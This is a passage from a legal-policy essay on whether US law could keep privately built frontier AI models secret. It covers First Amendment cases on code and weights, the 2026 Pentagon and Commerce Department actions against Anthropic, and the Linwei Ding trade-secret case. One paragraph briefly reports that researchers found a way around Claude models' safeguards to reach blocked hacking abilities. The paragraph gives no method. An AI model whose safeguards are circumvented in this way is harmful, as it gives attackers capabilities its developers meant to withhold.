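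The government would dispute the forecast. If a foreign developer was likely to release the weights of an equally capable model after a year, the company would have lost most of the later profits anyway, and the loss would fall to about $417 million. If Congress copied the compensation clause of the Invention Secrecy Act, and the agency accepted the lower figure but could not reach a settlement with the company, the agency could pay up to 75% of that amount, or $313 million, and the company could sue for more.

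The recipe would be worth much more than the model if it gave the company a lead in building successors. But the company would then be claiming compensation for models that nobody had trained, and a judge who followed Seto or Wheeler might award nothing for them.

Evidence would also be a problem. Judges can examine secret material in private, but if a claim required new classified disclosures, Nestor thinks the government would probably succeed in invoking the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence or even end a case. The company would do better to base its case on invoices and customer contracts than on what the model can do.

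## The encryption cases and free speech protection for code and weights

In the 1990s, the US government treated encryption software as a munition, and American judges had to decide for the first time whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers computer code. Their rulings are the closest precedents for a dispute over frontier AI, because they also concerned technical work that private people had done independently and that intelligence agencies wanted to contain. But the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech, and a lower court withdrew the most famous of these rulings.

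### Bernstein and the export rules

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to export his academic paper, his source code (the program as a programmer writes it) or a set of instructions in English. The department gave up its claim over the paper in June 1995, after he sued.

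The export rules covered posting code on any website that foreigners could reach, but generally did not cover the same code printed in a book. In December 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, whose officials considered only whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a denial in court.

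In May 1999, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Programmers write source code partly for each other, since a computer can't run it until another program has translated it into object code, the ones and zeros that control the machine. Snuffle was an unusually good example of code that expresses an idea. It filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything, because Bernstein had left out a component called a hash function. He wanted to show that it was absurd to restrict encryption when anyone could build it from hash functions, which the rules did not restrict.

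The government argued that it cared only about what the code did. The majority replied that code can be functional and still be protected as expression, since otherwise officials could require licenses for speech once computers obeyed spoken commands. It struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions, and provided no judicial review. But it added that much software is not expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge thought that exporting encryption code was more like supplying a tool, because far more people want to use the code than to read it.

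People often cite the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) for the slogan "code is speech", but the opinion has no legal force. The court withdrew it on September 30, 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, which never ruled. The government changed the export rules and, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), settled with Bernstein and let him post his work. Today's export rules have an exception for widely disseminated software, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog traces that exception to First Amendment values.

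### Junger and Corley

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post online encryption programs he had written for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but required a licence for an electronic copy if it contained the restricted code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court said judges should consider what the code does only when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. The government must also show that the harms are real and that its rules would reduce them "in a direct and material way".

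Because the rules had just changed, the court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the government had shown this. *Junger* is still binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, where it establishes that source code is protected, but not how easily the government can restrict it. The law professor Orin Kerr, whom Rozenshtein quotes, objected that by this reasoning a padlock is speech too, since the best way to learn how one works is to take it apart.

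*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) was much more favourable to restrictions. Film studios had obtained an order that stopped Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, from posting DeCSS, a program that unlocks copy-protected DVDs, or knowingly linking to it. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed that programs can be speech and noted that experienced programmers can read even object code. But it reasoned that a program, unlike a recipe, can act without anyone reading it, at the click of a mouse, and can spread around the world almost at once. Because the order was aimed at what DeCSS did, the court compared it to a ban on skeleton keys with slogans on them. It upheld the order, and the decision is still binding in that circuit.

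### Papers, training code and weights

Under these cases, a court would consider what people can learn from a piece of technical work and what a machine can do with it. Both vary across the parts of a frontier model.

Suppose the maker of the hacking model writes a paper about how it generated practice break-ins. The paper is speech, and in Bernstein's case the government stopped trying to license his paper. It is also fairly easy to count the training code as speech, because engineers write, read and discuss it as text. Mark and Scher's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes for this reason that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, but warns that a court might give a company's commercial algorithms less protection than an academic's. The paper calls its analysis a starting point.

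Training code also seems closer to speech than DeCSS was. Anyone could unlock a film with DeCSS in moments, but training code can't produce a frontier model without thousands of chips and a vast amount of data. The argument in *Corley* about instant effects therefore hardly applies to it.

It applies much better to weights, which a buyer can use as soon as they are on suitable computers. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code and think they are probably unprotected, since engineers do not discuss trillions of parameters one by one. They mistakenly say the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code. The panel left that question open, and *Corley* slightly supports protection.

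Their conclusion does not depend on that precedent, though. Rozenshtein argues that weights are mainly instructions to a machine and that even a skilled engineer cannot read them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes them either. They therefore fail the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which requires that someone meant to convey a particular message and that the audience would probably understand it. Trevino and Nikolich's *Securing the Weights* (2026) also treats sharing weights as conduct.

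Several organisations disagree. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication of open models. NTIA quotes the institute as saying that weights communicate information to a computer and that people who want to publish them have a protected interest in doing so. This argument is weak on its own, because the First Amendment protects communication with people. Rozenshtein was answering a comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla and signed by prominent academics in law and computer science. That comment argued more cautiously that courts might find that export controls on weights hinder scientific dialogue.

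The best version of this argument is that researchers study published weights to learn how models work, and cannot do all of this research through a company's website. This closely resembles the reasoning in *Junger*, but Kerr's padlock objection applies to it too.

Other writers base First Amendment protection on the choices a company makes in training a model. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects social media companies' editorial judgement when they moderate users' posts. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) applies this to a developer's choice of training data, objectives and safeguards. Paradis (2024) uses the same ruling to argue that laws aimed at language models raise urgent free speech questions. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) argues that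 Anthropic expresses values when it trains its Claude models, so the government may not force it to make a model with different values.

These arguments would be strong against an order restricting which opinions a company's model could express. They would help the maker of the hacking model much less, because breaking into a network does not express an opinion.

### Model outputs

The first court to consider whether a model's output is speech left the question open. The mother of a teenager who had died by suicide after using a chatbot brought the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech. *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?* reports that she drew on a separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human has made an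 expressive choice when an AI tool decides what to remove. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, notes that the case settled, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's decision. Her ruling was preliminary and does not bind other judges.

Scholars disagree mainly over whether speech needs a speaker. Salib argues that a model's output is not protected speech because it has no protected speaker, though the law gives weaker protection to tools that help people speak or listen. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that models lack the intention speech requires. Lyons thinks many outputs are protected, and Barthold bases protection on the public's right to receive information, whatever its source. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect outputs as an extension of the user's own speech.

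Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, asks whether a restriction affects human speakers or listeners. This seems the most useful approach because a judge can apply it without deciding what a model is. It also has a precedent from 1965, when the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without relying on any right of its foreign authors.

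If a bank asks the hacking model to explain a flaw in the bank's software, a person reads the answer and has an interest in receiving it. But in 2000 the Second Circuit refused to protect the signals of a currency-trading program whose sellers had told customers to follow them without second-guessing. The case against protecting commands that the hacking model sends straight to a network is even stronger, because they may have no human reader.

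Listeners' rights would matter more if the government classified a model than if it only banned the release of weights. Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use models, just as the government could not ban a video game, but he points out that most users reach models through the cloud and do not need the weights. That argument would not apply to classification, which would also remove the model from the public cloud.

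### Why bans and licences face different tests

How hard the government's task is depends on what it restricts and how.

| Kind of restriction | What the government must usually show |
|---|---|
| Order not to publish, on national security grounds | Near-certain, immediate and irreparable harm, under Justice Stewart's standard |
| Rule based on what speech says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule (strict scrutiny) |
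| Rule with another purpose that also burdens speech | An important interest and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary (intermediate scrutiny) |
| Rule that does not affect speech | A rational reason |

Enforcing research classification would forbid publication outright, which Mark and Scher call a classic prior restraint. A court would therefore presume it unconstitutional. Under a licensing system, people must wait for an official's approval before publishing, and courts may accept this if the procedure is fair.

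The usual safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The restraint must last only for a short, fixed period, a judge must be able to review it promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules clearly failed the first two requirements. That was enough, so the Ninth Circuit panel did not decide whether the government also had to start the court case, a point on which Supreme Court justices had disagreed.

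According to Mark and Scher, a licence does not need these safeguards if it is content-neutral, meaning that its purpose is unrelated to the message. Officials still need standards clear enough for a court to review. This could be a problem if Congress made approval of AI models compulsory but kept the standard secret, as it is under the voluntary June 2026 order, because a developer could hardly explain to a judge why a refusal was wrong.

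The type of safety test could also affect the level of scrutiny. Mark and Scher note that a test for bioweapon instructions has to examine what a model writes, so a court might treat it as content-based and apply strict scrutiny. A hacking test that records only whether the model got into a network would be easier to defend as content-neutral.

If strict scrutiny did apply, Mark and Scher think the government could still win by relying on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to train the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, which the government had designated as terrorist organisations, to resolve conflicts peacefully. The Supreme Court accepted that the law banning this training restricted speech but upheld it, reasoning that even peaceful help could free up resources for violence. It did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher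 argue that releasing a dangerous open-weight model would also make attacks easier.

The comparison is limited because the court stressed that the law covered speech to, or coordinated with, groups that the speaker knew to be terrorist organisations, and left people free to speak independently. *Holder* would help the government stop the maker of the hacking model from advising a hostile intelligence service, if Congress banned such advice. It would be much less help in stopping someone from publishing a paper openly.

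### Two orders to the maker of the hacking model

Suppose Congress has authorised officials to restrict dangerous AI, and they send a company two orders. The first forbids it from publishing a paper with the training code attached, and the second forbids it from releasing the weights.

The order about the paper would probably fail, because its purpose is to stop readers from learning something and any harm would be too distant to meet Stewart's standard. It would also be hard to defend under strict scrutiny, because it would suppress the pages on cleaning French text as well as those on break-ins. If a foreign company had already published a similar method, the ban would achieve little. Officials would have a much better chance if they asked the company only to remove a list of unrepaired flaws that the model had practised on. To defend the whole ban, they would need a judge who reasoned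 as Warren did in the *Progressive* case.

The order about the weights is clearly more likely to survive. A judge might decide that weights are not speech and require only a rational basis for the order. A more cautious judge might assume that publishing them is partly expressive and apply intermediate scrutiny, as the court did in *Corley*. Protecting hospitals and banks from intruders is at least as important as protecting films from copying, and the government could show that the model had broken into the test network in 14 of 20 attempts. The order would still let the company publish the ideas in its paper.

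The government could still lose. If an equally capable model were already free to download, the order might not reduce the harm directly, as *Junger* requires. Evidence that officials were punishing the company for its opinions would hurt the government's case more, because the order would then look like censorship. If officials also stopped the company from selling access through the cloud, they would have to justify cutting off every customer who reads the model's answers.

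This complicates Aschenbrenner's view that protecting the recipe was more urgent than protecting the weights. But the First Amendment does not stop a company from keeping its own recipe secret, and most leading developers want to. It mainly limits the government when a developer or independent researcher wants to publish.

Courts can rule on such orders only if somebody sues, and a company that depends on government contracts may prefer to comply. In June 2026, after the government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, the policy analyst Dean Ball asked who outside the AI companies would have the right to sue (quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*). Customers are probably the best candidates, since they could argue that they lost information they were entitled to receive. They would have a better case against an order that cut off their access than against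 one that withheld weights they had never planned to download.

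## Emergency powers and export rules used on Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supply, against the AI company Anthropic, and the Commerce Department used export control law to bar foreigners from the company's most advanced models. Congress wrote both laws for other purposes, and neither makes anything secret. But officials used them to try to decide who could have a frontier model and on what terms, which is much of what classification would do.

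### The Pentagon's demand in February

Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Pentagon under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which would have removed both limits. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until February 27 to accept. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Hegseth warned that the government could use the Act to compel the company to provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms.

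Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth then declared the company a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain instead of carrying out the threat. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small news site that quotes the court's opinion at length, dates his formal determination to March 3. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Rozenshtein had already noticed the contradiction in threatening both measures, since it is hard to call a company a danger to the supply chain while claiming that the country cannot defend itself without its product.

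Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin (2026) blocked the government's measures in March while the case went on, but noted that the Pentagon could still switch to other AI providers. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic and set aside the designation under the narrower statute. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that she found the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism.

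The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The 2018 statute behind it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it no longer works as the buyer needs. The majority held that this can include a company that openly trains limits into its model, even for good reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the full court probably would, because it had reversed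 similar panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The designation keeps Claude out of defence work and leaves everyone else free to buy it. It could still matter for secrecy, because a contract is the most likely way for officials to gain control over a privately built model. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the maker of the hacking model refused a clause letting the Pentagon decide who else could have the model, the majority's reasoning would not clearly apply, since refusing the clause does not change how the model works. But a company with large defence contracts might accept the clause rather than risk the designation.

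### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Act's powers over companies mainly concern supply. It also let the government requisition property until 1953, when Congress allowed that power to expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. This makes the Act a poor basis for Ackerman's plan to confiscate the AI companies.

Under the priority power, the president can make a company fill a defence order before its other orders. Agencies routinely use this power, including for software. If the maker of the hacking model served its customers from 10,000 chips and a defence order needed 2,000, other customers would share the remaining 8,000 and perhaps wait longer for answers. An order for all 10,000 would leave the public without access until the company found more chips. Even then, the order would not prevent the company from publishing its training recipe or putting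 the weights online.

The president can also require a capable company to accept a contract. This is a more promising way to impose secrecy, because officials could write secrecy terms into the contract and then classify the resulting work. However, Rozenshtein cites a regulation that by default lets companies reject an order for something they do not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet their regular terms. A company that had never sold exclusive rights to a model could object on both grounds. The Commerce Department can override the default, but a court would then have to decide whether the Act itself authorizes such an order. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, thinks Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted companies to make products they do not ordinarily supply.

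The allocation power comes closest to compelling silence. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence. Under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation directive can require a company to stop making something. Officials might try to use the power to reserve the hacking model for the military and a few banks.

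They would have trouble justifying this under another part of the statute. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption to that market. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a report by Congress's research service (CRS), describes this as a limit on the Act's compulsion powers generally. The condition suits materials like titanium, since metal used in a bicycle cannot also be used in a fighter jet, but the company can give the Pentagon a copy of its weights and still have its own. Computing time is scarce, but that scarcity has little to do with protecting the model from hackers. The power also fits research poorly, because telling an engineer not to describe a training method does not allocate anything. Baker found that presidents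 have barely used the power since the Korean War, so courts have had little chance to rule on these questions.

President Biden used the Act's information-gathering power in 2023 to require AI developers to report on their training, safety tests and weights, under an executive order that President Trump has since rescinded. The Act limits what officials may publish from information that companies supply in confidence, but a developer that sent the government a report on the hacking model could still publish that report itself.

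Rozenshtein focuses on supply, which is what Hegseth wanted. He thinks the government's power to compel supply depends on whether officials are asking for an existing product or a new one. If the government wanted Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that the model was the same and only the terms had changed. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of its service and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Neither argument is decisive, but Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

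Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The government could cite the Act's definition of services, which includes developing a critical technology item. Rozenshtein compares a retraining demand with the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A New York magistrate judge refused one such request in 2016, although the FBI was relying on a much vaguer statute. Forced retraining would also raise the unsettled question of whether a developer's training choices are protected speech.

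An order to keep a model secret would require the company only to stop dealing with other people, not to deliver an old or new product. That seems further from the purpose of the Act than anything Hegseth demanded.

Most of these powers are temporary. They lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, and as of February 2026 they were due to expire on September 30, according to CRS's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap spending law, moved the date to December 11. That law took effect in September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. President Trump used the Act in October to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). In early December, therefore, the powers to compel companies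 were still in force but would expire within days unless Congress renewed them.

A House bill would extend the Act by five years and let the president use the priority power only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. If the bill had been law in February, Hegseth's threat would have been much less credible without an emergency declaration from Trump.

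### The June 12 export directive

The Commerce Department acted much faster than the Pentagon. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, then its most advanced models. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the company as saying the restriction applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". It therefore covered foreign customers, allied governments and Anthropic's own foreign researchers in California.

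The letter came after another American company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could access hacking abilities the safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

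Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably separate foreigners from Americans at short notice. A company usually knows a customer's email address and payment details, but these do not establish nationality, and a business customer such as an American bank may employ a Canadian analyst. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to verify users' identities.

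Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain buyers in China. Just Security's analysis calls the method familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

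Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt that these grounds were enough. Controlled "technology" has to be information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not name one. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no source code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that some legislators thought existing law did not cover it. The military intelligence rule also applies only to particular countries, so fear of Russian spies does not obviously justify requiring a licence for an ordinary Canadian.

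The government can partly answer these objections. The statute explicitly allows interim controls by letter, and a model that writes working attack software is a plausible target for foreign intelligence services. The doubts about remote access are harder to answer because they come from the department's own published advice.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted a set of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved organisations operated and defended US critical infrastructure. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 in the exemptions. The same day, another developer announced that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, without sending a letter.

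The department withdrew the directive on June 30, 18 days after issuing it (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). By then Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. Dean Ball had asked who could sue, and Legion is the kind of plaintiff his question called for. But because the department withdrew the directive that Legion wanted a judge to cancel, the case may never produce a ruling on whether the directive was lawful.

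### What a ban on foreigners leaves open

For most of those 18 days, the directive blocked public access to the two models as completely as classification would have. After June 26 the arrangement looked even more like official secrecy, with a list of approved organisations and permission for particular foreigners, but the legal duties were very different. The table compares the two systems as applied to the hacking model.

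| Situation | Licence rule for foreigners | Classified model |
|---|---|---|
| An American bank employee without a clearance wants to use it | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A French engineer at the company wants to work on it | Needs a licence | Forbidden, with rare exceptions |
| A French engineer with permanent US residence wants to work on it | Normally allowed | Forbidden, with rare exceptions |
| An American researcher explains the training recipe to an American friend | Allowed | Forbidden unless the friend has a clearance and needs to know |
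| The company wants to publish a paper about it | Normally allowed | Forbidden if the paper contains classified information |

The licence column describes export rules as they usually work. Lutnick's order was unusual, and Anthropic read it as covering all foreign nationals.

Export rules place few limits on Americans, which is a serious gap if the main worry is the training recipe. An American employee could leave the company, join a rival and explain the whole method there without exporting anything, though the first employer might sue over trade secrets. A spy who is an American citizen could also use the model lawfully until he passed something abroad.

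Publication is another gap, because export rules exempt unclassified material that anyone can freely get. A developer that wanted to defy a directive might argue that posting its weights online took them outside the rules. The government would answer that posting them was itself an unlicensed export. A court might well agree with the government about weights, but it would find it harder to agree about a paper, for the reasons that helped Bernstein.

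### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Lutnick did not cite the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the main American sanctions law, though a future president might. The act applies once the president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The president can then block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Presidents use the act to freeze hostile governments' assets and to forbid Americans to trade with them.

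The government can use export control law without declaring an emergency. Export controls restrict who may receive a particular kind of item, such as an advanced chip, whereas the government usually uses the emergency law to forbid certain dealings with a foreign party or in response to a foreign threat. After an older export control statute lapsed in 2001, presidents used emergency powers to keep the export regulations in force until Congress passed the 2018 Act.

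The emergency law also has an exemption that could matter a lot for AI. Since 1988, the law has not let presidents use it to regulate or prohibit the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as books, films and recordings. Congress widened the exemption in 1994 to cover any format or means of transmission. In 2020, two federal judges relied on it when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, because people use the app to share information.

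A research paper about the hacking model would fall within the exemption fairly easily. It is less clear whether the weights would, because although they are numbers in a file and the exemption covers any format, their main use is to run a machine. The model's answers may not qualify. The Treasury Department, which administers most sanctions, generally treats the exemption as covering only material that already exists at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks. On that reading, a foreigner might have a better claim to the weights than to a single reply, which seems backwards if the aim is to contain dangerous abilities.

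The exemption does not cover, for example, exports that break espionage law or some items already under export controls. It would therefore do little to protect someone who sent a properly classified model abroad, but it would make the emergency law a weak tool for making something secret in the first place. The law also requires a foreign interest, which government lawyers might find in a company with foreign investors but would struggle to find in a conversation between two American engineers.

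The Supreme Court narrowed the law on February 20, 2026, four days before Hegseth met Amodei. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held 6–3 that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. The ruling left the president's power to prohibit foreign transactions in place, so it has little direct bearing on a ban on selling AI services to Chinese companies. It matters for AI mostly because of the reasoning some of the justices used.

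### The major questions doctrine and the need for a new statute

The major questions doctrine requires clear authorisation from Congress before the executive branch uses a power of vast economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a little-used provision to move US electricity generation away from coal. A year later it used the doctrine against President Biden's plan to cancel about $430 billion in student debt. Judges become suspicious when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old law, especially if Congress has considered granting that power but has not.

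A permanent secrecy system for AI would invite this suspicion. If the Commerce Department issued a general rule under the 2018 export law requiring a licence for any use of a model that could break into well-defended networks, it would be departing from 15 years of its own advice. Banks, hospitals and software companies would have to change how they work. The pending bill on remote access would also count against the rule. Under the Defense Production Act, the government would have to explain why a law about filling military orders lets it stop a company from filling other customers' orders. Rozenshtein thinks the doctrine would weigh more heavily the further a demand went beyond priority access to existing products.

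Many lawyers share Mark and Scher's view that lasting secrecy for private AI research would need a new act of Congress. The classification order requires government ownership or control, export law requires a foreign recipient, and the Defense Production Act is about supply. Officials could not easily combine them to make an American keep privately funded domestic research secret. Judges also prefer to read unclear statutes in ways that avoid constitutional problems, and a broad ban on publishing research would raise serious ones.

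Rozenshtein describes the doctrine as the basis of the tariff decision, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it. The other three thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough, and the three dissenters argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs at all. No majority has therefore decided whether the doctrine limits a president who acts against a foreign threat. An order about Chinese military intelligence is also closer to traditional foreign affairs than a tax on imports is.

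Defenders of executive power can add that Congress chose broad language on purpose. It told the Commerce Department to control emerging technologies before anyone knew exactly what they would be, and it exempted most of the department's export decisions from the usual court review of agency action. The September ruling against Anthropic also shows that judges may read a security statute generously when the Pentagon says a risk is urgent.

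These are good arguments for a temporary ban on foreign access, but much weaker ones for secrecy at home, because the government could not cite foreign affairs to justify stopping one American from teaching another how to train a model. The lawyers who want a new statute have the better case on the text of the laws.

But officials may not need to win that argument to get what they want for a while. Baker observed that a power the government might have can give it enough leverage to get a result. Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand and went to court, but it obeyed Lutnick's letter at once, and the letter was no longer in effect by the time any judge could have ruled on it. A company has little reason to spend years fighting an order it expects to last a few weeks, but it would have a strong reason to sue if it expected to lose its main product permanently.

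## The Linwei Ding prosecution and criminal penalties for disclosure

The government can already imprison people for stealing a company's AI secrets, even if those secrets are unclassified. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the data centres where Google trains its models. The government therefore already provides much of the threat of prison that Aschenbrenner wanted.

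### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, so he had permission to read confidential documents about them. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. He copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. This helped him get past Google's monitoring of file transfers. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

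The trade secrets concerned the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines and software that join thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. The material Ding took was closest to the engineering know-how in a training recipe. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking any model's weights.

Within weeks of the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. That November he pitched it to investors in Beijing and circulated a document about Google's computing platform that said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

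Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files from China. He told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. A colleague had been scanning his badge at the office entrance to make it look as if he was at work. At the end of the month, Google learned of the Beijing pitch, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

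### The verdict, the acquittal and the sentence

Prosecutors charged Ding twice for each of seven categories of trade secrets, once with theft and once with economic espionage. Economic espionage also requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for it. According to Courthouse News, Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled that prosecutors did not have to show that China had sponsored the theft or that Ding had handed anything over. The jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

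On August 20 Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts, for lack of evidence that he intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit. A major weakness in the case was that the theft charges covered uploads up to April 2023, but the evidence about the government dated from that autumn, when Ding cited Chinese policy to investors and applied to a state talent programme. By then, Chhabria wrote, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)), but nothing indicated that he meant to give it the secrets. Prosecutors had argued in June that Ding's downloading the files to his own laptop in December 2023 was part of the same crime, but Chhabria replied that they had not presented it to the jury that way.

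The distinction matters because a law about intent depends on what the person intended at the time of the crime. Prosecutors had stronger evidence of intent against Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Chung* (2011), which upheld his conviction, describes letters to and from China going back to 1979. The think tank FDD (2026) wrote in February, while Ding's conviction still stood in full, that these prosecutions succeed less often than similar ones because intent to benefit Beijing is hard to prove.

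On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reports two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. The seven theft counts carried up to 70 years if served consecutively. Chhabria's August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), which may help explain the short sentence. Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

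### What each offence requires

The table gives the main federal offences that could apply when someone discloses technical secrets. The maximum sentences are for each count.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | State of mind | Whom it covers | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | Taking, copying or receiving a trade secret | Intending or knowing that a foreign government or its agent will benefit | Anyone | 15 years |
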